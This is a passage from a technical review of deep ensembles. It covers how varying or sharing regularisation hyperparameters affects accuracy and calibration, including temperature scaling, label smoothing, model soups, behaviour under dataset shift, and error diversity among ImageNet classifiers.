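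Their model has label noise of variance σ², which affects all members alike if they train on the same data. It also has training noise of strength ν, a crude stand-in for the way each training run of a neural network ends in a different solution. Training noise is independent between members. For M members with the same penalty λ, and as many training examples as weights, their formulas give an expected error of

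(σ² + ν/M) · G + λ(σ² − λ) · dG/dλ, where G = ½(√(1 + 4/λ) − 1).

The number of members, M, appears only in ν/M, because averaging reduces training noise but not the label noise that the members share. With σ² = ν = 0.2, the formula gives these values.

| Members | Best λ | Error at the best λ | Error at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.436 | 0.471 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.358 | 0.430 |

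An ensemble of four models that uses the penalty tuned for a single model still does much better than one model, but it misses about a fifth of the possible improvement.

Sollich and Krogh also studied an early hyperparameter ensemble of ten linear models with weight decays from 0.001 to 1, each trained on a random 80% of the data. With equal weights, the ensemble did worse than one model with the best possible weight decay. With optimised weights, it came close to that model when there was no training noise and beat it when there was some. The wide range of weight decays made this result less sensitive to the unknown level of label noise. The ensemble therefore needed a way to favour its useful members as well as a varied penalty. Greedy selection provides this by picking some networks repeatedly. The comparison did not include an ensemble of ten models that shared a well-chosen penalty.

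### One shared weight decay, chosen in two ways

Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested the idea in neural networks. They gave every member of an ensemble the same weight decay, chosen from a grid to minimise either the members' average validation NLL or the ensemble's. They used a 16-layer wide residual network for CIFAR-10, a graph network for NCI1 (chemical compounds in two classes), an MLP for the Covertype forest data and a recurrent network for AG News (news articles on four topics). The ensembles had four members for CIFAR-10 and NCI1, and eight for Covertype and AG News. The arrows run from the weight decay chosen for a single network to the one chosen for the ensemble.

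| | Weight decay | Error rate | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00075 → 0.00056 | 4.09% → 4.12% | 0.129 → 0.127 | 0.009 → 0.006 |
| NCI1 | 0.0032 → 0.0027 | 19.22% → 18.47% | 0.443 → 0.435 | 0.034 → 0.034 |
| Covertype | 0.000056 → 0.000018 | 3.31% → 3.16% | 0.084 → 0.083 | 0.001 → 0.004 |
| AG News | 0.000056, unchanged | 7.55% | 0.232 | 0.020 |

The best weight decay fell in three of the four cases, as the linear theory predicts. The gains were small, and different scores improved on different datasets. On CIFAR-10, unlike on Covertype, calibration improved but the error rate did not.

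The gains in NLL came from greater diversity on NCI1 and from better members on CIFAR-10. On NCI1, the reduction in NLL from diversity grew from 0.037 to 0.050, while the members' mean NLL rose slightly, from 0.480 to 0.485. This is the expected trade of slightly worse members for more useful disagreement, although the change in the members' NLL is within the noise. On CIFAR-10, the members' mean NLL fell from 0.160 to 0.157, and the reduction from diversity stayed at about 0.03.

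On CIFAR-10, removing weight decay altogether raised diversity's contribution to 0.200, but made the members so much worse that the ensemble's NLL nearly doubled to 0.247. On Covertype, the ensemble without weight decay had the best test results of all, with an NLL of 0.082 and an error rate of 3.11%, although its members had a worse NLL than regularised ones.

These gains look too small to explain all of the hyper-deep ensemble's lead. On CIFAR-10, the better shared weight decay lowered NLL by about 1.6%, whereas the hyper-deep ensemble of wide networks had an NLL 8% lower than its deep-ensemble baseline. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and because Fredsgaard and Schmidt tuned only a single weight decay, while the hyper-deep search covered six L2 strengths and label smoothing. Tuning all seven together, with every member sharing the same values, might lower NLL by more.

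Finding a good shared setting takes a lot of computation, since each candidate setting needs a complete ensemble. Trying 100 settings with four members each means training 400 networks, compared with 112 for the hyper-deep ensemble. The hyper-deep procedure may also find a good shared setting, since its final candidate networks include a complete deep ensemble for each selected setting.

### Stopping the members together

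Early stopping ends training when the validation score no longer improves, which limits overfitting much as an L2 penalty does. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained networks without weight decay and stopped either each network by its own NLL or all of them together by the ensemble's NLL. Joint stopping let the members train longer and consistently gave the ensemble a lower error rate and NLL. The ensemble's ECE improved on three datasets and stayed about the same on NCI1.

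The longer training generally worsened the members' own NLL and calibration, although they classified more examples correctly. It did not consistently increase their disagreement, which, as measured by entropy, rose on AG News, fell on Covertype and barely changed on the other two datasets. The ensemble can therefore gain from members trained past their individual best point even when they do not disagree more. Joint stopping also needs almost no extra computation if the members train in parallel, unlike a joint search for weight decay.

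Any choice based on the ensemble's score requires validation data that no member has trained on. If each member holds out different examples, the members together train on all the data, but no unseen examples are left for a fair test of the whole ensemble. This arrangement did worst in the early-stopping experiments. Fredsgaard and Schmidt proposed a compromise where neighbouring members share half of their held-out examples, so that pairs can be tested. The compromise helped on NCI1 and Covertype when the held-out share was large. Greedy selection also needs validation data that no member has trained on, and networks taken straight from a search never train on the validation images.

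Separate validation sets are riskier when members share weights, because examples held out from one member can still affect it when other members train the shared matrix on them. In BatchEnsembles of four on CIFAR-10, Fredsgaard and Schmidt found signs of such leakage when the rank-one factors started close to 1, but not when they started as random signs. The starting values can also determine whether members become near-copies, even in a network of fixed size. With all members holding out the same images, random signs gave an entropy difference of 0.106 and an NLL of 0.258, while factors with a standard deviation of 0.1 around 1 gave 0.007 and 0.440, compared with 0.086 and 0.221 for the deep ensemble. Part of the NLL gap between the two starting values may come from training time, since early stopping ended the low-diversity runs much sooner.

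### Why calibrated members can make an under-confident ensemble

Suppose three networks sort images into two classes. Each gives its chosen class a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so each is perfectly calibrated. If their errors are independent, the average of their predicted probabilities behaves as follows.

| | Share of images | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
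| All three agree | 52% | 0.80 | 98.5% |
| Two against one | 48% | 0.60 | 80.0% |
| All images | 100% | 0.70 | 89.6% |

Suppose three independent networks choose between two classes, each with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.8. When all three agree, that is strong evidence that they are right, but averaging leaves the confidence at 0.8. When one disagrees, the average falls to 0.6, although the majority is still right 80% of the time. Real networks share many of their errors, so averaging usually causes less underconfidence than in this example.

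Wu and Gales (2021) proved in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that an ensemble's confidence on any input cannot exceed its members' average confidence, because some members may prefer a different class from the one the ensemble picks. So if each member's average confidence equals its accuracy, an ensemble that is more accurate than its average member must be under-confident overall.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, linked the size of the effect to disagreement. For two classes, let y be 1 or 0 and p the predicted probability that y = 1. They define the deviation from calibration as

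D(p) = E[(y − p)²] − E[p(1 − p)],

which is zero for a calibrated model and negative for an under-confident one. For an average of M members,

D(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ D(pₘ) − (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[(pᵢ − pⱼ)²].

The last term grows as the members' predictions differ more. Half of it equals the amount by which averaging lowers the expected squared error, so the disagreement that improves the Brier score also pushes the ensemble towards under-confidence.

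In their experiment with residual networks on the full CIFAR-100 training set, this helped over-confident members and hurt calibrated ones.

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
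| Ensemble scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Calibrating the members before averaging their predictions more than doubled the ensemble's ECE and worsened its NLL. Averaging first and then fitting one temperature, an order called "pool-then-calibrate", gave the best NLL.

Wu and Gales found the same under-confidence on CIFAR-100 with LeNet, DenseNet and wide residual networks. They also combined ensembles of four different architectures, calibrating each ensemble before combining them with fitted weights. The combination was again slightly under-confident, and applying one more temperature lowered its ECE from 0.022 to 0.012 and its NLL from 0.577 to 0.570. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a hyperparameter ensemble because its components differ by design, although in architecture rather than regularisation.

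### Data augmentation and soft labels

Data augmentation trains networks on altered copies of the training images. Some forms, such as flips and crops, leave the label unchanged. Mixup blends two images and their labels, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets those proportions as its target. Like label smoothing, this gives the network soft targets and makes it less confident.

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, applied mixup to deep ensembles, BatchEnsembles and Monte Carlo dropout with a wide 28-layer network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup improved the accuracy of all three but worsened their ECE. It had already made the single networks under-confident, and averaging their predictions increased the under-confidence. On ImageNet, where they tested BatchEnsemble, ECE rose only from 0.020 to 0.021.

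Adding members can also make calibration worse. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. ECE rose from 0.073 for one network to 0.124 for four and 0.139 for fifteen, although the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.440 and 0.432. Scaling after averaging brought the ECE down to about 0.03 for both ensembles and improved their Brier scores further.

Wen and colleagues corrected the problem during training by applying mixup only to classes on which the network was currently over-confident. They tested this with BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-100, in combination with AugMix, an augmentation method that leaves the labels unchanged. Ordinary mixup raised the ECE from 0.030 to 0.042, while the selective version lowered it to 0.024 with nearly the same accuracy as ordinary mixup. AugMix alone did not cause under-confidence, which suggests that mixup's soft labels were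 the cause.

They checked this explanation with label smoothing on CIFAR-10. Smoothing worsened the ECE of all three kinds of ensemble, especially at strengths of 0.2 and above. Label smoothing can therefore improve the calibration of single networks but harm that of their ensemble. However, all members of an ensemble had the same smoothing strength, so the experiment did not test ensembles that vary it.

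Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, gave each ensemble member a different data augmentation. This improved calibration and accuracy on both ordinary and shifted data. They mixed some unaugmented images into the training data to avoid miscalibration on ordinary images. Varying a training setting between members therefore need not harm calibration, but the result may not carry over to label smoothing, which changes how confident the targets are rather than the images.

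### One temperature or several

Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared two ways of temperature-scaling an ensemble. Individual scaling fits a separate temperature for each member by minimising that member's NLL. Joint scaling applies one temperature to all members' logits, chosen to minimise the NLL of the averaged prediction. The table shows the ensemble's ECE when all members held out the same 5% of the training data.

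| | No scaling | Individual scaling | Joint scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| NCI1 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Covertype | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| AG News | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

On AG News, scaling each member individually lowered the members' average ECE from 0.038 to 0.016 but doubled the ensemble's ECE. On CIFAR-10, joint scaling raised the members' ECE from 0.012 to 0.017 but improved the ensemble's calibration. The calibration of individual members is therefore a poor indicator of how well the ensemble is calibrated.

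On NCI1, the ensemble did better without joint scaling. The held-out 5% was only about 164 graphs, so the fitted temperature may have been unreliable. With just 50 held-out images on CIFAR-10, joint scaling raised the average NLL from 0.129 to 0.544, with very large differences between runs. Holding out more data makes the temperature more reliable but leaves less for training, and 1–5% usually worked best. Scaling the logits before averaging and scaling the averaged prediction gave almost identical NLL and ECE, but only the second method guarantees that the predicted classes stay the same.

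After joint early stopping, temperature scaling brought no consistent further improvement. The ensemble's validation NLL had already guided how confident the members became.

### Members with different label smoothing

None of these studies gave members different smoothing strengths, so the consequences for such ensembles are inferences. One inference is that selecting members by the ensemble's NLL can reward over-confidence. For example, the three networks in the two-class example could become more confident, going from 0.80 to 0.95, without changing their choices.

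| Members' confidence | Members' mean NLL | Ensemble's NLL | Ensemble's NLL after one fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.411 | 0.282 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.316 | 0.288 |

The over-confident networks make a better ensemble, although they are worse alone. Diversity's contribution more than triples, from 0.089 to 0.324, even though the networks choose the same classes as before. The advantage disappears once each average has its own temperature. A search over label smoothing that uses unscaled NLL may therefore partly be a compute-intensive way to set the ensemble's temperature.

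This could explain some of the hyper-deep ensemble's lower NLL in residual networks, since Wenzel and colleagues varied label smoothing there and did not report scores after temperature scaling. It cannot explain all of the improvement, because accuracy also rose in all four comparisons of four-member ensembles, and a temperature applied after averaging does not change accuracy. It would be fairer to choose the deep ensemble's shared setting by the ensemble's NLL, and to fit one temperature to each ensemble's average before comparing them.

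Using different smoothing levels also affects how much each member influences the average. Suppose an unsmoothed network gives class A a probability of 0.99, and a network trained with α = 0.2 gives class B 0.90, the highest value its two-class targets allow. The average favours A with 0.545. It would follow the unsmoothed network in every such disagreement, even if both networks were equally reliable. A single joint temperature does not remove this imbalance, because it rescales both networks' logits by the same factor.

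One remedy would be to temperature-scale each member separately, average the results, and then fit another temperature to the average. Scaling the members would even out the differences in confidence caused by their targets, and the final temperature would correct the under-confidence caused by averaging. Wu and Gales followed a similar order with their four architectures, but neither they nor the other authors tried it on members with different smoothing. This remedy would still leave some damage, because a temperature cannot restore the information about similar classes that smoothing removes from a network.

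## Calibration on shifted data when members are trained differently

A temperature fitted on clean validation data can fail to calibrate predictions on shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues showed this in 2019 by comparing temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and several approximate Bayesian methods on images, text and advertising clicks. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the shift grew. Temperature scaling did well on clean data but fell behind under even moderate shift. Deep ensembles performed best under shift on most measures, and about five members gave most of the benefit.

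All members of those ensembles used the same configuration. In some later experiments, members also differed in learning rate, architecture or training data, so the results give some evidence on whether varied training helps under shift.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network that has already learned from other data. In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues started from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, and fine-tuned it 72 times on ImageNet. Each run used random choices of learning rate, weight decay, label smoothing, data augmentation and training length. They then combined the networks in two ways. An ensemble runs every network and averages the outputs, while a "soup" averages the weights and runs one network:

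ensemble: (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x; θₘ)

soup: p(y | x; (1/M) Σₘ θₘ)

A soup averages the weights of several networks into one, so a soup of 72 networks needs no more computation at prediction time than a single network. Averaging works only if the networks' weights are close enough that the weights between them also perform well. Two networks trained from different random starts may detect the same features with different units, so averaging their weights would mix unrelated features. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually stay close enough, unless the learning rate is too high.

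Averaging the members' probabilities and averaging their weights also give different results when members disagree. For example, two members of a two-class ensemble might give class A log-odds of 4 and −2. Their probabilities for A are 0.98 and 0.12, which average to 0.55. If the logits are linear in the weights, averaging the weights averages the log-odds to 1, which is a probability of 0.73. Deep networks are not linear in their weights, so this is only a rough guide to how a soup (a weight-averaged model) behaves.

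The table gives the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets, which include sketches, artistic renderings and objects in unusual positions. The greedy versions add a network only if it improves accuracy on held-out ImageNet images.

| | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Soup of all networks | 80.0% | 51.5% |
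| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble of all networks | 81.2% | 50.8% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9% | 49.4% |

Both kinds of averaging helped more under shift than on ImageNet. Greedy selection raised the ensemble's accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it by more than a percentage point on the shifted sets. Hyper-deep ensembles may have the same problem, because they also choose their members by their scores on clean validation data.

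None of these rows repeats the best setting with different random seeds, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from varying the hyperparameters. Wortsman and colleagues measured calibration on 20 networks that differed only in their random seed, because hyperparameters also affect calibration. Averaging either the predictions or the weights improved accuracy, but only averaging the predictions improved calibration. The paper therefore supports averaging predictions when calibration matters, but it does not test whether varying the hyperparameters improves calibration.

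### Label smoothing under natural shifts

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested calibration on eight datasets, using shifts that occur in practice rather than artificial corruptions.

| Dataset | Images and number of classes | What changes in the shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Photographs, 17 | Subgroups within each class |
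| Entity30 | Photographs, 30 | Subgroups within each class |
| iCam | Wildlife photographs, 182 | Location and class frequencies |
| DomainNet | Photographs, 345 | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings and sketches |
| CameLyon | Tissue slides, 2 | Hospital and staining |
| EMBED | Mammograms, 4 | Scanner |
| CXR | Chest X-rays, 2 | Scanner, patients and disease frequency |
| RETINA | Eye scans, 5 | Equipment, patients and disease frequency |

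They trained six architectures from scratch on each dataset and fine-tuned four large pretrained networks, plus a fifth on the medical datasets. Each network was trained with five losses, including ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing with α = 0.05, entropy regularisation, and a combination of the last two. Entropy regularisation subtracts 0.1 times the prediction's entropy from the loss, which penalises confident predictions. They used the same smoothing and regularisation strengths for all datasets, chosen for the best average calibration on unshifted data, because data from a future shift is not available for tuning.

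In a ten-class example, a network that minimises its training loss exactly gives the true class a probability of 0.9996 with entropy regularisation alone, 0.955 with label smoothing alone, and 0.921 with both. Entropy regularisation has little effect by itself because training on ordinary labels pushes the probability towards 1. Label smoothing removes that pressure, so the same entropy term then lowers the probability by another 0.03.

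The measurements agree with this. Among single networks trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE of the five losses on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE under shift was half that of ordinary training. Neither penalty alone was as consistent. All the losses gave similar accuracy, so the improvement came from better confidence estimates.

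Most of this advantage disappeared once the networks' probabilities were recalibrated, for example by temperature scaling, and no loss then consistently beat ordinary training. For single networks under shift, label smoothing therefore seems to have largely corrected overall confidence, which temperature scaling can do by fitting one number, without retraining. Roschewitz and colleagues measured ECE and the Brier score but not how well confidence ranked right predictions above wrong ones. Xia and colleagues had found that smoothing damages this ranking, especially on unfamiliar images, so a lower ECE under shift would not necessarily help a doctor choose which scans to review.

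### Ensembles of different architectures

Roschewitz and colleagues built each ensemble from three networks chosen at random from those they had already trained. They kept networks trained from scratch separate from fine-tuned ones, and compared ensembles trained with ordinary cross-entropy to ensembles trained with both penalties.

Six architectures, five losses and eight datasets make 240 networks trained from scratch. Five pretrained networks on four medical datasets and four on the other four, again with five losses, make 180 more. The total matches the 420 networks the paper reports, which implies one network for each combination. Three members trained with the same loss must therefore have differed in architecture or pretraining, not in the strength of label smoothing or entropy regularisation.

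These mixed-architecture ensembles were better calibrated than their members on average, on both ordinary and shifted data, whichever calibration method the researchers used. But the study did not include ensembles of one architecture trained from several random starts, so it does not show whether mixing architectures was better than repeating one.

On all eight datasets, without recalibration, ensembles trained with both penalties had a lower ECE and Brier score under shift than ensembles trained with cross-entropy. But on ordinary test data, their ECE was worse on Living17, Entity30, EMBED, CXR and DomainNet. The penalties lower confidence, which can explain both results. Networks tend to be over-confident on shifted data, so lower confidence helps there. On ordinary data, averaging has already lowered confidence, and the penalties can lower it too much.

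Pretraining made a larger difference than any of these choices. Fine-tuned ensembles had much lower calibration errors than ensembles trained from scratch, and a separate comparison of model sizes indicated that this was due to pretraining rather than network size. Ensembles of fine-tuned networks gave the best results overall. If varying regularisation helps networks trained from scratch, it might therefore help fine-tuned networks much less, because they have less miscalibration to correct.

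### Calibrating before or after averaging

On unshifted data, Rahaman and Thiery found it best to average the members' predictions and then fit a temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that scaling after averaging generally gave better calibration on ordinary test data, but scaling each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on the shifted sets. They recommend scaling first for anyone who expects a shift.

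The earlier two-class example of three independent, calibrated networks shows how this can happen. If a shift lowers each network's accuracy from 80% to 65% but leaves its confidence at 0.8, the ensemble's accuracy falls from 89.6% to 71.8%.

| ECE of the ensemble | Clean data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Members calibrated, average left alone | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Average scaled with a temperature fitted on clean data | 0.01 | 0.13 |

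On clean data, the unscaled average is badly under-confident, with a mean confidence of 0.70. The shift lowers its accuracy much more than its confidence, which falls to 0.66, so the ensemble ends up only slightly under-confident. The final temperature removes the under-confidence on clean data, but confidence still falls much less than accuracy under the same shift, so the ensemble becomes over-confident. Calibrating the members first works here only because the ensemble starts out under-confident, and after a milder shift it would be more under-confident than it is here.

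This also affects the remedy suggested earlier for members with different label smoothing, which was to scale each member, average the predictions and then scale the average. Scaling the average should help on data like the validation set but may harm calibration on shifted data.

Roschewitz and colleagues had a better method for single networks. They added photographs of textures to the images used to fit the temperature, and gave every class the same target probability on those photographs. This raised the temperature and clearly improved calibration under shift, even though the textures were unrelated to the task. For ensembles, the same step often worsened calibration on shifted data and worsened it even more on unshifted data. One likely reason is that averaging had already lowered the ensemble's confidence, and this step lowered it further. A method that calibrates single networks well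 under shift therefore needs to be tested again on the ensemble.

### Augmentation in crop segmentation

Experiments that change data augmentation give only indirect evidence about hyperparameter ensembles, because augmentation is not one of the three regularisers. In *ST-LoRA*, Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) studied segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. They measured accuracy as the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over the classes.

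One study compared two kinds of ensemble. The first trains all the weights of a pretrained network. The second, ST-LoRA, freezes most of the pretrained weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to chosen layers. In both, the members are snapshots from a single training run. The learning rate repeatedly falls and jumps back up, and the procedure saves a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. Deep ensembles train their members separately, so even the first kind is not a deep ensemble.

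In their experiment on shifted data, Farag and colleagues trained networks to separate cauliflower plants from soil in drone images. They trained the "homogeneous" ensembles without augmentation and the "heterogeneous" ones on randomly rotated and flipped images. They then tested the ensembles under 80 conditions, including changes in brightness, noise, rotation and zoom.

Among the fully trained ensembles, those with augmentation were much better calibrated under shift but segmented the images less accurately. For ST-LoRA, augmentation improved both calibration and accuracy. The researchers conclude that diverse members are critical to the calibration of fully trained ensembles.

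The experiment does not establish that training members differently improves calibration on shifted data, because it compares augmentation with no augmentation. The main text describes a separate augmentation policy for each member, but according to an appendix, augmentation was random throughout the run and no member had its own policy. A single network might have gained just as much from the rotated images. The networks with augmentation had also trained on one of the test shifts, rotation.

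A separate analysis by Farag and colleagues suggests that diversity accounted for the smaller part of the change. They trained another network on images of sweet peppers and measured the entropy of its predictions on the pixels that show peppers. The ensemble's entropy is the sum of its members' mean entropy and the disagreement among them.

| | Members' mean entropy | Disagreement | Ensemble's entropy |
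|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained, no augmentation | 0.174 | 0.056 | 0.230 |
| All weights trained, augmentation | 0.440 | 0.074 | 0.514 |
| ST-LoRA, no augmentation | 0.263 | 0.048 | 0.311 |
| ST-LoRA, augmentation | 0.446 | 0.079 | 0.525 |

Augmentation increased disagreement between members, but about 94% of the increase in the fully trained ensemble's entropy, and 85% of the increase in ST-LoRA's, came from members being individually less certain. If the cauliflower networks changed in the same way, the ensembles could have become better calibrated under shift mainly because each member was less confident. Label smoothing could have the same effect in a hyperparameter ensemble.

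On the pepper images, Farag and colleagues also compared fully trained ensembles with ST-LoRA, using the same augmentation for both. In a paired test over five random seeds, the fully trained ensembles had a significantly lower ECE averaged over 35 shifted conditions, at 0.020 against 0.030. The difference in segmentation accuracy was not significant. The ECE result conflicts with their description of ST-LoRA as the best calibrated method under nearly all shifts.

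Farag and colleagues varied the dropout rate of the low-rank matrices from 0.1 to 0.3 and tested the ensembles on corrupted pepper images. Rates of 0.2 to 0.25 preserved segmentation accuracy best. A rate of 0.3 gave the best calibration when the corruption altered pixel values, such as by changing brightness, but lower rates were better for geometric changes. All members of an ensemble had the same rate, so the study did not test varying dropout within an ensemble. The results do suggest a reason to try it, since the best rate depends on the type of shift, which may not be known in advance.

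### Cloud cover and shared features

In satellite imaging, ensembles only partly offset the loss of calibration caused by shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They left each encoder unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its features, which is a common way to use such encoders. They added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

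Under cloud, mean accuracy over four classification datasets fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at severity 3 and 15% at severity 5. Confidence fell much less, so almost every model became over-confident. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images did not help. At cloud severity 3, it raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose encoders.

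The ensembles averaged five linear classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They reduced expected calibration error (ECE) somewhat at severity 3, but most of it remained. With one encoder, Prithvi-v2-300, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.009 at severity 1 and 0.026 at severity 3, but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5.

The members of these ensembles could not differ much in their predictions. With fixed features, the training loss of a linear classifier is convex, so runs with different seeds converge to nearly the same solution. All five members also receive the same features, so if a cloud causes the encoder to represent a forest like a lake, every member is affected. The result is therefore weak evidence against ensembles of separately trained networks. Varying the L2 strength of the linear classifiers would give them different weights, but they would still depend on the same distorted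 features.

Choosing an encoder by its calibration on clean images did not help either. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again under cloud, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.07 at severity 3 and 0.04 at severity 5. Accuracy rankings were more consistent, with a τ of 0.39 at severity 3. If the same holds for networks that differ in regularisation, greedy selection on clean data would give little control over an ensemble's calibration under shift.

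Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty about the function it has learned. This roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. The penalties of Roschewitz and colleagues also improved calibration under shift but worsened it on ordinary data.

For single classifiers, rejecting the least confident tenth of predictions on clean images raised the accuracy on the rest, but this gain shrank towards zero as the corruption became more severe. Temperature scaling cannot restore this gain, but combining members that make different mistakes could. That is a stronger reason to vary their training than a lower ECE.

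### Isolating the hyperparameters

None of these experiments isolates the effect of varying hyperparameters on calibration under shift. Wenzel and colleagues' comparison on corrupted CIFAR-10 images comes closer, because it includes deep ensembles with fixed hyperparameters. The mean accuracies of all its ensembles were similar, and without temperature scaling, any difference in calibration could be due to a difference in overall confidence.

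A controlled test would compare two ensembles with the same size, architecture, pretraining, augmentation and search budget. The members of one would differ in L2 regularisation, dropout or label smoothing, while the members of the other would all use the best shared setting. Both ensembles would need temperature scaling on unshifted data. The comparison should report ECE, how well confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones, the confidence of individual members, and their disagreement. Otherwise an ensemble of less confident networks could be mistaken for one that detects unfamiliar data.

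## Which differences in training make networks err differently, and whether that pays

Networks can be trained with different starting weights, hyperparameters, architectures, objectives or data. These differences help an ensemble only if they lead the networks to make different mistakes. Most experiments on this measure accuracy rather than calibration, but they show how much varying the hyperparameters changes a network's errors compared with varying the other factors.

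### Eighty-two ImageNet models

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, trained or collected 82 image classifiers and compared them with one base model, a 50-layer residual network (ResNet-50) with 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet test images. Fifty-one of the classifiers differed from the base model in hyperparameters. The main text lists dropout, DropBlock (which switches off whole patches of a layer's output), learning rate and weight decay, and the appendix adds label smoothing and a few changes of width or depth.

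They measure difference by error inconsistency, the share of test images that exactly one of two networks classifies correctly. Two networks with 76% accuracy and unrelated errors would have an error inconsistency of 2 × 0.76 × 0.24, or 36%. The base model and a copy retrained from new starting weights had only 8.5%, so they shared most of their mistakes.

A weak network has a high error inconsistency simply because it is wrong more often. To limit this effect, the main analysis includes only networks with 74–78% accuracy, which leaves 26 of the 51 hyperparameter variants.

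| What differs from the base model | Error inconsistency | Features needed for 76% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 8.5% | 2,304 |
| Hyperparameters | 8.5–11.3% | 2,057 |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% | 1,392 |
| Training objective | 12.5–12.8% | – |
| Dataset | 12.5–23.0% | 512 |

The last column comes from a test of what the networks had learned. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues pooled the final-layer features of the base model and another network, ranked them by a measure of diversity, and trained a linear classifier on the highest-ranked ones. If the two networks detect different things, the classifier should need fewer features. Changing the hyperparameters reduced the number needed by 247 on average compared with changing the starting weights, which is 14% of the reduction from changing the dataset. The researchers increased the number of features in steps of 256, so the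 reduction of 247 is smaller than one step.

The networks trained on other datasets had learned from different and often much larger collections of images, an advantage that changing hyperparameters cannot provide. One of them, ALIGN, had an accuracy of 75.5% alone and 83.4% when combined with the base model. The categories are also cumulative, since a network trained on a new dataset usually has a new architecture and new hyperparameters too.

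Later work on other kinds of model found a similar order. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found that their errors correlated more within a model family (0.67) than between families (0.53). *Training Diverse Graph Experts for Ensembles* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested over 200 ensembles of graph networks on 14 datasets. Changing the starting weights changed the errors least, and changing the hyperparameters, architecture and choice of training data had increasingly large effects, in that order.

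Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues temperature-scaled every network before combining it with the base model, because this gave the most accurate ensembles. They did not report the NLL or ECE of the ensembles, so their results cannot show whether different errors led to better calibration.

### One setting at a time

The appendix lists each network separately, which makes it possible to compare the hyperparameters. Error inconsistency alone is misleading here, because even within the 74–78% range a network may differ from the base model mainly by being worse. The useful images are those that only the new network gets right. If the base model has accuracy a and the new network has accuracy b, their share is

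(error inconsistency − (a − b)) / 2.

The fourth column below applies this formula with a = 76.5%. The other figures are from the appendix.

| New network | Its accuracy | Exactly one right | Only the new network right | Accuracy combined with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New starting weights only | 76.2% | 8.5% | 4.1% | 77.31% |
| Dropout 0.1 | 76.9% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 77.23% |
| Dropout 0.5 | 75.0% | 9.7% | 4.1% | 77.06% |
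| Dropout 0.7 | 74.5% | 10.6% | 4.3% | 76.89% |
| Label smoothing 0.2 | 76.2% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 77.44% |
| Label smoothing 0.5 | 75.5% | 10.3% | 4.7% | 77.26% |
| Weight decay 0.00005 | 75.9% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 77.23% |
| Weight decay 0.0002 | 75.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 77.16% |
| Weight decay 0.00001 | 74.1% | 10.3% | 4.0% | 76.70% |
| Learning rate 1.0, weight decay 0.00001 | 75.7% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 77.53% |

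Raising dropout to 0.7 increased error inconsistency by a quarter, but almost all of the increase came from images that the new network got wrong and the base model got right. Lowering weight decay to 0.00001 had the same effect. In both cases, combining the new network with the base model gave a less accurate ensemble than combining the base model with a copy retrained with its original settings.

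Only four of the 26 hyperparameter variants did better than the retrained copy, and the largest lead was 0.22 percentage points, or about 110 of 50,000 images. Each figure comes from a single trained network, and the best of 26 will look good partly by luck. These results give little reason to expect that varying one hyperparameter will improve accuracy much.

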